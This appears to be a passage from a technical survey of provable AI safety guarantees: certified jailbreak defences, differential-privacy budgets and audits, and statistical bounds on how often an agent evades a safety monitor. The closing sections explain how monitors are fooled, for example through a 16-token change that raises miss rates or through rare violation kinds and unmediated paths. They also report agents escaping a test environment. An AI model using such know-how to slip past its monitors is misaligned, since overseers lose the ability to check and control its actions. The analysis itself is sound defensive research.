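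SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks that stop working when the prompt's characters are randomly changed. Its value depends on how often attacks do stop working, which the proof doesn't address. The theorem derives the result of the vote from the failure rate of single copies, which is useful for choosing N and q. The claim that the model is safe rests on the measured failure rate, so it is a forecast about attacks similar to those tested, and "guarantee" is too strong a word for it.

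Some evidence supports the forecast, but it covers only one kind of adaptive attack. Robey and colleagues built an adaptive version of GCG that optimised against a substitute for SmoothLLM, and it did no better than the ordinary version.

### Random ablation

*Ablation* hides part of the prompt in each copy. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep a random selection of tokens from the user's message, mask the rest, and take a vote across the copies on whether the model refuses. They leave the developer's instructions unmasked. The adversary class, again defined by a count, contains every attacker who replaces at most R tokens of the message, even one who knows everything about the model.

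Take a message of 20 tokens, 2 of them adversarial, and let each copy keep 5 at random. The chance that a copy misses both adversarial tokens is

C(18, 5)/C(20, 5) = (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) = 21/38,

or about 0.55. Such a copy is identical to one made from the message before the attack, so the model's response to it is the same. The attacker can influence only the other 17/38 of the copies, or about 0.447. At worst she turns every refusal among them into compliance, which lowers the share of refusals by 0.447. Refusal is therefore certain to keep its majority only if more than 0.947 of the copies led to a refusal beforehand.

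Let ρ be the chance that a copy omits every changed token. The proof requires the winning answer's share of copies to exceed the runner-up's by more than 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and the algorithm, as printed, require only 1 − 2ρ. In the example, 1 − 2ρ is −0.105, so any majority passes. A message refused in 60 per cent of copies would receive a certificate, although two replaced tokens could reduce the refusals to 15 per cent. The printed test can therefore certify an answer that an adversary within the restricted class could change.

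The reported radii do not follow from the proof either. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70 per cent of the tokens, and report that this certifies an average of 14.6 changed tokens against GCG. The proof requires more than half of the copies to miss the changed tokens, but when 70 per cent of tokens are kept, even a single changed token appears in 70 per cent of the copies, so the proof cannot certify any change. With 10 per cent of tokens kept, it could cover at most six changes, but the paper reports a median of 28. At that setting, Llama-3-8B, the one model they tested, scored 34.2 per cent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9 per cent when it kept 70 per cent of the tokens.

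The proof also compares messages of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not added ones, and GCG usually adds tokens. Certification used 100,000 copies per prompt and about 450 hours of GPU time in total. In the paper's experiments, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent. That result does not depend on the theorem and is still evidence that the defence helps against GCG.

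### Conversations of several turns

A certificate for one message weakens over a conversation. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, it stays safe for t turns with probability at least pᵗ. If p is 0.95, the bound is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this by sorting conversations into clusters and estimating safety within and between clusters separately. Their attacker can change up to five characters in each message and chooses the changes after seeing the conversation so far. They tested six models. For LLaMA-2, the reported lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.36 after five turns and 0.02 after twenty, which guarantees almost nothing. GPT-4o had the highest bounds, 0.55 after five turns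 and 0.32 after ten. Certifying one open model took about two and a half hours on a single GPU.

Even these figures are estimates. The theorem requires the probability of staying safe under the worst permitted edit, but Liu and colleagues estimated it from 100 sampled edits per cluster. An attacker would look for a rare edit that always works, and the sample would probably not include it.

One of the claimed improvements is also impossible. It replaces p with β, the probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps some distance from unsafe states. Every turn that counts toward β also counts toward p, so β can never be larger than p, and βᵗ can never be a better bound than pᵗ.

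Liu and colleagues also tested conversations that moved step by step from an innocent topic to a harmful request. LLaMA-2 stayed safe in 55 per cent of the five-turn trials, above the bound of 36 per cent. They acknowledge that the certificate does not cover such attacks, and that their scripted version was weaker than the original attack, which adapts to the model's replies.

### Requests reworded from scratch

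None of these certificates covers an attacker who rewords the request. Rewording changes most of the tokens, far more than any of the radii allow. The proof for erase-and-check does not apply either, because no set of deletions recovers the original request. The filter may still recognise the new version as harmful, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The same is true when the attacker translates the request, presents it as fiction or spreads it over several messages.

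These methods are common. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found that most jailbreaks act on the prompt as a whole and need only ordinary access to the model. None of these certificates therefore covers the typical attack.

Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, by Ji, Hou and colleagues, addresses them with a vote over copies of the prompt that a program has transformed at the level of meaning, but only experiments support this defence. To prove a guarantee, someone would first have to define which prompts count as rewordings of the same request, and researchers face the same difficulty with images.

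## Differential privacy and the size of its budget

Differential privacy compares only datasets that differ in one person's data, so it does not need a definition of which inputs mean the same thing. The data holder chooses a number, the *privacy budget* ε, that limits how much the output can reveal about that person.

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census, and Google has released a language model trained with it. Researchers have trained models with privacy budgets ranging from 1, where the guarantee rules out a good deal, to 100,000, where it rules out practically nothing.

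### Noise on a count

In the strict form given earlier, one person's data can change the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Machine learning mostly uses a looser form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, state as

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of outputs and every two datasets x and x′ that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data.

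A data holder can meet the strict form by adding random noise to a count. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient can change this number by at most 1. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, describe the Laplace mechanism, which in this case adds noise z with the probability density

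(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|).

If the true count is 100 with Alice and 99 without her, the probability densities of a published figure t in the two cases are proportional to e^(−ε|t − 100|) and e^(−ε|t − 99|). The distances |t − 100| and |t − 99| never differ by more than 1, so the ratio of the densities is at most e^ε for every t. The published figure is, 95 per cent of the time, within 3 of the true count when ε is 1 and within 30 when ε is 0.1.

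The term δ allows exceptions, which proofs about machine learning usually need because they rely on Gaussian noise. Far out in the tails, the ratio between the two densities exceeds any fixed factor, and δ covers those rare outputs. But de Fondeville (2026) notes in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* that the definition does not limit what happens in the exceptions. A program that picks one record at random from a million and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε at 0 and δ at one in a million. Data holders therefore usually choose a δ far below one divided by the number of records.

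### Epsilon as odds

Suppose an attacker puts the probability that a dataset includes Alice at p. By Bayes' rule, her odds after seeing the output are her earlier odds times the ratio of the output's probability with Alice's record to its probability without it. That ratio is at most e^ε. When δ is zero, her certainty can therefore rise to at most

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε)).

| ε | Odds grow at most | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a million |
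|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% | 0.00027% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 17% | 0.002% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 55% |

An attacker can reach these limits. If Alice has diabetes and the attacker knows every other patient's diagnosis, the attacker reaches the limit whenever the hospital publishes a figure of 100 or more, which happens half the time. With more complicated systems, the attacker usually learns less.

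The table also shows why people cannot tell from ε alone how worried to be. Nanayakkara and Hullman point out that ε measures relative risk, while many people want to know the absolute risk. A budget of 8 can raise a 1 per cent suspicion to near certainty, but a one-in-a-million guess remains very unlikely to be right.

If the question is what Alice's record contains, rather than whether the dataset includes it, the odds may grow by a factor of up to e^(2ε), because changing a record amounts to removing it and adding another. For a simple count the limit is still e^ε, since changing a record also moves the count by at most 1. An agency that won't let the odds more than double would then need an ε of at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for such a count.

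Pathiraja and Reiter's version of this calculation assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else don't depend on Alice. This assumption can fail if the dataset is small and the attacker already knows how many people have cancer, or if the records are related to one another. What the output reveals about other people may then shift the attacker's view of Alice beyond the table's limits.

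### Adding up releases and people

Each release can multiply the attacker's odds again, so the budgets of successive releases add up. If the hospital published its diabetes count every week with fresh noise and an ε of 0.1, the total for a year would be 5.2, enough to turn even odds into 99.5 per cent certainty. The attacker only has to average the 52 figures, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to 2 if the true count stays the same.

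For a group of people, one multiplies ε by the size of the group. Removing a family of four means removing four records in turn, and each removal can change the probabilities by e^ε. A budget of 1 per person is therefore a budget of 4 for the family. The exceptions grow faster, because for k people δ becomes

δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With Gaussian noise, simple addition overstates the total for repeated releases. Let μ be the largest shift that one person's data can cause in the output, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the rule for combining two releases:

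μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

A release with μ = 0.25 has an ε of about 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding ε over sixteen such releases would give a budget of about 15. Under the rule for Gaussian noise, their combined μ is 0.25 × √16 = 1, which corresponds to an ε of only 4.38 at the same δ.

### Private training

Neural networks learn in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes a *gradient* for each example, which is a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's parameters so that it does better on that example. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard method for private training, changes each step as follows:

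1. Pick a random batch by including each example with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a limit c, shrink it to length c. With c at 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every number in the sum.
5. Change the parameters a little in the direction of the noisy sum.

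Clipping ensures that no example can shift the sum of the gradients by more than c, just as no patient could shift the hospital's count by more than 1. The program can therefore match the noise to c. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, gives the total budget over all the steps. Adding up the budgets of the individual steps gives accurate neural networks an ε far above 10,000. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021), better accounting lowers the proven ε to below 10 for the same training.

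The guarantee also covers whatever anyone does later with the trained model, because no calculation on the output can increase ε unless it uses the private data again.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and published weights, shows how large such a training run can be. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report 100,000 steps, each with about 518,000 sequences of text. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.61c on every parameter, so over a billion parameters it is about 19,000 times as long as the longest permitted gradient. It would overwhelm a small batch, but half a million gradients that point in similar directions can outweigh it.

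Choosing batches at random also lowers the calculated privacy loss, because the attacker does not know which batches contain a given sequence. The training text contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence enters about four batches in the whole run.

The result is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Given the stated dataset size, this δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, and the usual advice is to choose a far smaller value. In general, a program could publish a random sequence in full and still satisfy a δ this large. DP-SGD doesn't do this, because its Gaussian noise means the guarantee can also be stated with a much smaller δ and a moderately larger ε.

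Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8. Some of the difference comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training method. Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Image models can lose a lot of accuracy too. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) cites an accuracy of 39.2 per cent on ImageNet for fully private training with an ε of 8, against about 90 per cent without privacy.

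### One sequence or one person

The definition refers to one person's data, but the data holder has to decide what counts as one person's data. This is the *unit of privacy*. It may be a record, a household or everything that came from one user, and the same ε gives very different protection depending on the unit.

Suppose a company trains a model on its employees' e-mails with an ε of 1, and Alice wrote 50 of them, each one sequence long. If the unit is a sequence, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73 per cent sure that the company used one particular e-mail. If the attacker wants to know whether the company used Alice's e-mails at all, the rule for groups gives an ε of 50, which lets the odds grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee is vacuous. If the unit is a user, the 73 per cent limit covers all 50 e-mails together, including a secret that Alice mentioned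 in every one.

Budgets therefore mean little without their units, as three published examples show.

| System | Use | ε | δ | Unit of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-coin survey | Sensitive survey questions, proposed in 1965 | 1.1 | 0 | One answer |
| VaultGemma | Released to the public in 2025 | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Image classifier audited by Steinke and colleagues | Research | 8 | 10⁻⁵ | One image |

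VaultGemma's training sequences don't correspond to whole documents. The training program joined short documents together and split long ones, so a long article by one author spans several units. The program also sampled some documents up to seven times, though most sources contributed fewer than three copies. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. For a sequence that appears seven times, the group rule gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attacker going from even odds to practical certainty that the training text included the sequence.

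### Trusted parties and uncounted data

The guarantee covers only the output, so people have to trust whoever holds the raw data unless they add the noise themselves before handing over their data.

In the two-coin survey, each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes three quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes one quarter of the time, so nobody ever holds a reliable list of answers. The ratio of these two probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

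This makes the estimate much less accurate. With 10,000 respondents, the coins give the estimated number of true yeses a standard deviation of about 87 people. A trusted data holder who added Laplace noise to the true count could offer the same ε with a standard deviation of 1.3.

A budget also covers only the stages of development that use differential privacy. Many developers start with a model trained on public text or images and use differential privacy only when they adapt it to private data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can mislead people, because it may already have memorised personal details from the public data. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start but built its vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces without it, so the budget doesn't cover anything that the vocabulary might reveal.

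Cyffers describes how this kind of accounting can lower ε without improving privacy. Some researchers train a model on one public image collection and then use a similar or overlapping one as the private data. If the public collection contains copies of the private images, the total ε should account for those copies.

The definition does not count learning facts about a population, such as the racial make-up of Alice's district, as a breach. Thirteen privacy experts surveyed for *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) broadly agreed with this limit. They considered accurate guesses about people outside the dataset a matter for a wider ethical debate rather than for the measurement of disclosure.

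### Measuring leakage by attack

In an *audit*, researchers attack a private system to find a lower bound on its leakage. They usually add examples designed to be easy to detect, called *canaries*, to the training data and then try to tell which canaries the system was trained on.

Suppose an attack flags a share T of the canaries in the training data and a share F of those left out. If δ is zero, the definition requires T to be at most e^ε × F, so ε must be at least the natural logarithm of T/F. The auditors then lower this figure to allow for chance.

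In 2021, Nasr and colleagues reported an attack on image classifiers with a proved ε of 4, in which the attacker could only query the finished model. The attack flagged 1.7 per cent of the examples used in training and 0.2 per cent of the others. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.1, but with 1,000 trials the lower bound on ε at 95 per cent confidence was only 0.31. Much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 therefore came from the small number of trials. With that many trials, even an attack that was right every time could have given a lower bound of no more than 5.6.

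They then gave the attacker more power in stages. She could insert a harmful example, then watch every training step, then insert any gradient she liked, and finally design the whole dataset. With all these powers, the attack reached the proved bound, so nobody can prove a smaller ε for the same training method without excluding some of these attackers.

Nobody trains a useful model on a dataset designed by an attacker, and ordinary data might have leaked much less than such a dataset. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2023 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The attacker could watch every training step and insert a canary gradient that was zero everywhere except at one position, then check that position in each noisy sum. Other examples contribute almost nothing there, so only the noise hides the canary.

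The auditors knew that the noise was Gaussian, so they could use common outcomes to infer how often rare ones occur. This reduced the number of training runs from thousands to two. For proved budgets of 1, 4 and 8, the audit found lower bounds of 0.95, 3.73 and 7.09. A more cautious statistical method lowered the last figure to 5.80. The auditors measured individual steps and used theory to combine the results, so the audit could miss some software faults, such as a biased choice of batches.

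Training a very large model even twice for an audit is impractical. Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single run. They made 5,000 canaries, flipped a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and guessed the results of the coin flips after training. When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε limits the expected share of correct guesses to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 98.2 per cent for an ε of 4. If the share exceeded this limit by more than chance could explain, the true ε would be larger than claimed. Adding the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 76 per cent.

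This audit found an ε of only 3.5 where the proved ε was 8. Part of the shortfall comes from reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess. In an idealised test with Gaussian noise and a known ε of 4.38, the method could show an ε of no more than 2.7.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps each canary's score, which is the sum of its traces over the whole run, and fits one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones. The distance between the curves, together with their widths, gives a lower bound on ε. This bound was 6.7 for a proved budget of 8. It relies on the extra assumption that the other training examples leave no trace in the canaries' directions, which the experiments supported.

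| Audit | What the attacker sees | What she may add | Training runs | Proved ε | Lower bound found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Answers of the final model | An ordinary image | 1,000 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Every step | Any gradient, and a dataset of her design | Not comparable | 2 | About 2 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every step | Any gradient | 2 | 8 | 7.09 |
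| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | The final model | A blank or mislabelled image | 2,000 | 8 | About 1.6 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Every step | Any gradients | 1 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Every step | Any gradients | 1 | 8 | 6.7 |

### Attackers who see only the final model

The audits that come close to the proved bound assume an attacker who watches the training and inserts gradients. This is realistic in *federated learning*, where many participants train a model together by sending in gradients, and each can follow the model during training. Most companies, however, publish only the finished model or let people query it.

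Against attackers of that kind, the lower bounds are much smaller. In the 2023 study, the highest was about 1.6 for a proved ε of 8. The bounds for other datasets and network designs were much lower, and the audit found no leakage on a dataset of random images.

The explanation may be that hiding the intermediate steps protects people, or that the attacks are weak. For some simple kinds of model, researchers have proved a smaller ε when the data holder publishes only the final model, but they have no comparable proof for deep neural networks. In the 2021 experiments, hiding the intermediate steps made little difference to the attacks with harmful examples.

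Later work shows that weak attacks explain at least part of the gap. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used optimisation to find canary images that leave a stronger trace in the final model. For larger budgets, this raised some lower bounds to several times their earlier values. At an ε of 1 the gains were less consistent, probably because the noise hid even the best canaries. *UniAud* (2025) cites an earlier lower bound of about 1.3 for attackers who see only the final model, where the proved ε was 4, and its own method found a higher lower bound in a single run.

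Tests on language models depend just as much on the attack. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to company e-mails, mostly without differential privacy. They had a language model write the canaries, using a setting that makes it choose unusual words. The adapted model memorised these texts more readily than the canaries from earlier studies, so audits with the older canaries would have understated the leakage.

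They also examined synthetic e-mails, which the adapted model had written and a company might publish in place of the real ones. Earlier audits looked for copied phrases or similar sentences. Mitchell and colleagues instead trained a second model on the synthetic e-mails and attacked that model. This revealed much more about the original canaries, because the second model picked up faint traces spread over the whole collection.

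In the main test of VaultGemma, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, while every comparable Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but the test does not measure fainter traces that an attacker could use to tell whether a passage was in the training text.

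### The dispute over large budgets

In 2021 Nasr and colleagues wrote that researchers commonly accept guarantees they know to be practically meaningless because they expect the actual privacy to be much better. One group had trained language models with an ε of 100,000 and argued that this might be safe because attacks found little. The factor e^100,000 has more than 43,000 digits, so any safety such a model has must come from something other than the proof.

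A budget of 8 is harder to judge, because the protection it gives depends on what the attacker wants to know. An attacker who starts out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that a dataset includes Alice could become nearly certain that it does. But suppose the attacker wants to guess a random nine-digit number that appears only in Alice's record. If the model was trained without the record, the attacker has a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. If the model was trained with it, the chance is at most e^8 times as large, plus δ, or about one in 77,000 when δ is 10⁻⁵.

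The same guarantee therefore provides almost no protection against membership inference but strong protection against the extraction of an unlikely secret. It stops protecting the nine-digit number only when ε reaches about 21, where e^ε passes a billion.

Cyffers defends large budgets with a similar argument. A survey might ask people for their favourite of 3,790 emoji and randomise the answers. To report the true emoji three quarters of the time, as the two-coin survey does for yes-or-no answers, it would need an ε of about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that a budget that looks very high may leave as much doubt as a low one when there are many possible answers.

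The example works only if the attacker starts with no idea of the answer. If she has already narrowed it down to two emoji and the survey reports one of them, the odds in favour of that one grow by a factor of 11,367, and she can be 99.99 per cent sure of it. Defending large budgets on the assumption that she is ignorant gives up one of the main attractions of differential privacy, which is that it holds whatever the attacker already knows.

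The experts surveyed by Pilgram and colleagues took the stricter view that ε does not adequately describe the risk of disclosure unless it is close to zero. They also agreed that data holders should test differentially private synthetic data for leaks as they would any other synthetic data. The survey covered only synthetic tables, and its organisers recruited the panel largely through one journal and one conference on data privacy. Cyffers objects to replacing ε with such tests, because they measure only known attacks and often don't show what happens when a data holder publishes several results. That objection is a good reason to keep reporting ε, but it doesn't make a large ε informative, and the panel asked for tests in addition to the privacy proof.

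Tests show that noise can protect people well beyond what the proof guarantees. In their 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues also trained image classifiers with clipped gradients but no noise, which gives no finite ε. An attacker who saw only the final model could demonstrate a leakage of at least 23 with the tightest clipping and 41 with the loosest, where the maximum demonstrable with that number of trials was 44. With enough noise for a proved ε of 8, the same kind of attack on the same kind of network found a leakage of about 1.6.

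A data holder who relies on the 1.6 is betting that attacks will not improve much. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can add more noise to their copies, and later attackers can use methods that the auditors did not have. Those attackers could exceed 1.6, though the proven limit of 8 would still apply.

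## Bounds on how often a monitor can be evaded

Erasure, certified radii and privacy budgets limit what a model reveals or how easily an attacker can change its answers. AI agents also take actions, such as sending e-mails, moving money and editing files. A *monitor* is a classifier, probe or rule that flags or blocks actions that break a policy. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that the monitor is now commonly a language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

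A violation is an action that breaks the policy. The *miss rate* is the share of violations that the monitor fails to flag, and the *false-block rate* is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. Many monitors give each action a risk score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. A monitor that blocks everything never misses, so a bound on the miss rate means little without the false-block rate.

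### Testing with known violations

Suppose testers show a monitor n violations, drawn independently from the population it will face in use, and it catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The largest p that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

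because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose an agent's tasks have 50 steps, and its operator will accept a 5 per cent chance that a violation gets through during a task. A miss rate of 5/50 = 0.1 per cent is low enough, because the chance over the whole task is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Setting 3/n to 0.001 gives n = 3,000, so the monitor has to catch about 3,000 test violations without a miss. A single miss raises the number of test violations needed to about 4,700. Three thousand rewordings of thirty scenarios would not be enough, because they are not independent.

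The calculation allows for an agent that attempts a violation at every step. If it attempted only one per task, a miss rate of 5 per cent would be enough, and about 60 caught violations would establish that rate. But the agent controls how often it tries, so an operator who doesn't trust it needs the larger number.

Test sets can be far smaller than this. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested monitors on 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Even if a monitor had caught all 35, the test would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 8 per cent, which is too weak to guarantee anything over 50 steps. In one of Ray's comparisons, the eleven monitors missed between 11 and 29 per cent at a fixed threshold.

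### Calibrating the threshold

A developer can also use known violations to choose the threshold. The monitor scores n of them. For a target miss rate t, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × t rounded down. With 99 violations and a target of 5 per cent, k is 5.

The proof requires the next violation to be *exchangeable* with the 99, meaning that the 100 violations are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the monitor misses the violation only if that score is among the lowest five. The chance of that is at most 5 per cent, however good the monitor is.

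A bad monitor achieves this by blocking a large share of instructions. If there are too few violations to calibrate on, k is zero and the only safe choice is to block everything. A target of missing at most 5 per cent of violations requires at least 19 for calibration. Ray calibrated on half of the 35 at a time, so all 23 monitors in that test blocked every instruction. With a target of 10 per cent, a monitor based on Google's Gemma 2 missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions.

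For a target miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the method needs 999 violations rather than 3,000, but it meets the target only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. When the developer draws a single set of 999, there is a 37 per cent chance that the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 0.1 per cent. A monitor with a miss rate that high would pass the test with 3,000 violations less than 5 per cent of the time.

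Ray also shows how to avoid dividing the limit by the number of steps. The developer calibrates on whole tasks and counts a task as a failure if any violation in it scores below the threshold. Nineteen tasks can then be enough for a 5 per cent limit, but they have to be exchangeable with real ones. If fewer than one real task in twenty contains a violation, even a monitor that never blocks anything meets the limit.

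### When chance does not choose the cases

Exchangeability fails when an adversary picks the violations. Suppose a monitor catches every kind of violation except one, which makes up one in 10,000 of the population that the testers sample. A test with 3,000 violations will probably include none of that kind. The test result is still correct for violations that turn up by chance, because the monitor misses only 0.01 per cent of them. But an agent that has found the exception can use it every time, which raises the miss rate to 100 per cent.

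The assumption can also fail without an adversary, because an agent changes its behaviour after the monitor blocks an action. Ray ran an agent 949 times on AgentDojo tasks that contained malicious instructions. The stricter of two monitors cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78 per cent of the agent's proposed actions, and task completion fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent.

Ray then compared 389 runs with unmonitored runs of the same tasks. The strict monitor stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on. The more lenient monitor stopped 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but they show why scores from unmonitored runs may not predict what happens once a monitor starts blocking.

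Calibration data also goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Violations collected from an older model may therefore make a monitor look better than it will be against a newer one.

### An adversary with a limited budget

Ray's theory includes a bound for a hostile setting. The adversary knows the scoring rule and the threshold, and can alter what the monitor reads by up to a fixed budget, such as a number of inserted tokens. Let η be the most that any such alteration can add to the miss rate, at any threshold. If the developer calibrated each of H steps to a miss rate of δ/H, then

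Pr(a violation gets through) ≤ δ + H × η.

The proof adds up the miss rates over H steps. Calibration keeps the average miss rate at or below δ/H, and the adversary adds at most η to it, so the total is at most δ + Hη. In the example with δ at 5 per cent and H at 50, an η of 0.05 per cent raises the limit to 7.5 per cent, and an η of 2 per cent raises it above 100 per cent, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

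A developer who knows η can restore the original limit by calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η. Here the target is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 per cent, which requires at least 1,999 calibration violations instead of 999 and causes more false blocks. If η is at least δ/H, no positive target remains, and the method blocks everything.

For many monitors η seems to be far too large. Ray made one fixed change of 16 tokens to the text that eleven monitors read. The miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for eight of them, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. The Gemma 2 monitor's miss rate rose from 23 to 80 per cent. Because η is the worst case over all changes and thresholds, it is at least as large as the effect of this one change. For those eight monitors, that effect is roughly 200 to 600 times the 0.1 per cent allowed in the example. Ray measured the effect at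 a single threshold, so it might be smaller at a stricter one.

Attacks can give only a lower bound on η, but the developer needs an upper bound. A certificate could provide one for some kinds of changes to the input, as erase-and-check does for a limited number of tokens added to the end of a prompt.

Even when η is known, the adversary class is narrow. The budget allows changes to what the monitor reads while the action stays the same, and the violations must still be exchangeable with those in the calibration set. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that switches to a kind of violation the monitor tends to overlook, even though the switch uses none of the budget.

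### Adding more monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss 1 per cent of violations, and an action goes ahead only when neither flags it. The pair misses 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, only if their errors are independent. When both monitors miss the same violations, the pair misses 1 per cent and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, as Ray notes, the individual miss rates guarantee only that the combination misses no more than the best single monitor.

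A second monitor can also add false blocks. If each monitor wrongly stops 5 per cent of permitted actions, the pair wrongly stops between 5 and 10 per cent. In the worst case, the operator gets no extra protection and twice as many false blocks as with one monitor.

One reason to expect monitors' errors to overlap is that language models learn from similar text. Another is that the same 16-token change weakened eight of Ray's eleven monitors, although this does not show how often they missed the same violations. Averaging the scores of three monitors raised the AUROC only to 0.839, from 0.814 for the best one alone. An operator who wants to claim a joint miss rate of 0.01 per cent has to test the monitors together. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 30,000 violations without a joint miss.

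### Forcing every action through a checked interface

Checking some rules doesn't require judging what an agent intends. Suppose an agent may send at most £1,000 a day to any one recipient. A gate keeps a daily total for each recipient and allows a transfer only if the total would stay at or below £1,000. The total starts at zero and no permitted transfer can take it over the cap, so the agent cannot exceed the cap whatever sequence of transfers it proposes. This proves that the miss rate is zero without testing the gate on a sample of violations.

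In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this idea to the software that connects a model to its tools. They represent the model as a procedure that may return any action on a defined list. Using a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they prove that the software produces only effects that the policy allows, whichever actions the model returns. They verified PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents.

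*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) defines similar rules for agents that look for security flaws. In its example, an agent may test only the subdomains of one client's website, send only two kinds of read request, up to 10,000 in total, and report only to the operator. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send the findings elsewhere, the agent might try to obey them, but the gate blocks the request because that destination is not permitted.

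All these proofs assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*, and security engineers have long called it *complete mediation*. David and colleagues also require the gate to have the classic properties of a reference monitor, which are that nobody can tamper with it, it runs every time, and people can review it.

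Whether a real system meets the condition is a separate question. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. An engineer who can list every path out of a system can check each one. If the paths can't all be listed, "no path bypasses the monitor" is a claim about endless possibilities, and no number of passed tests proves it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment that the company had tested and validated, through a path the monitor did not cover.

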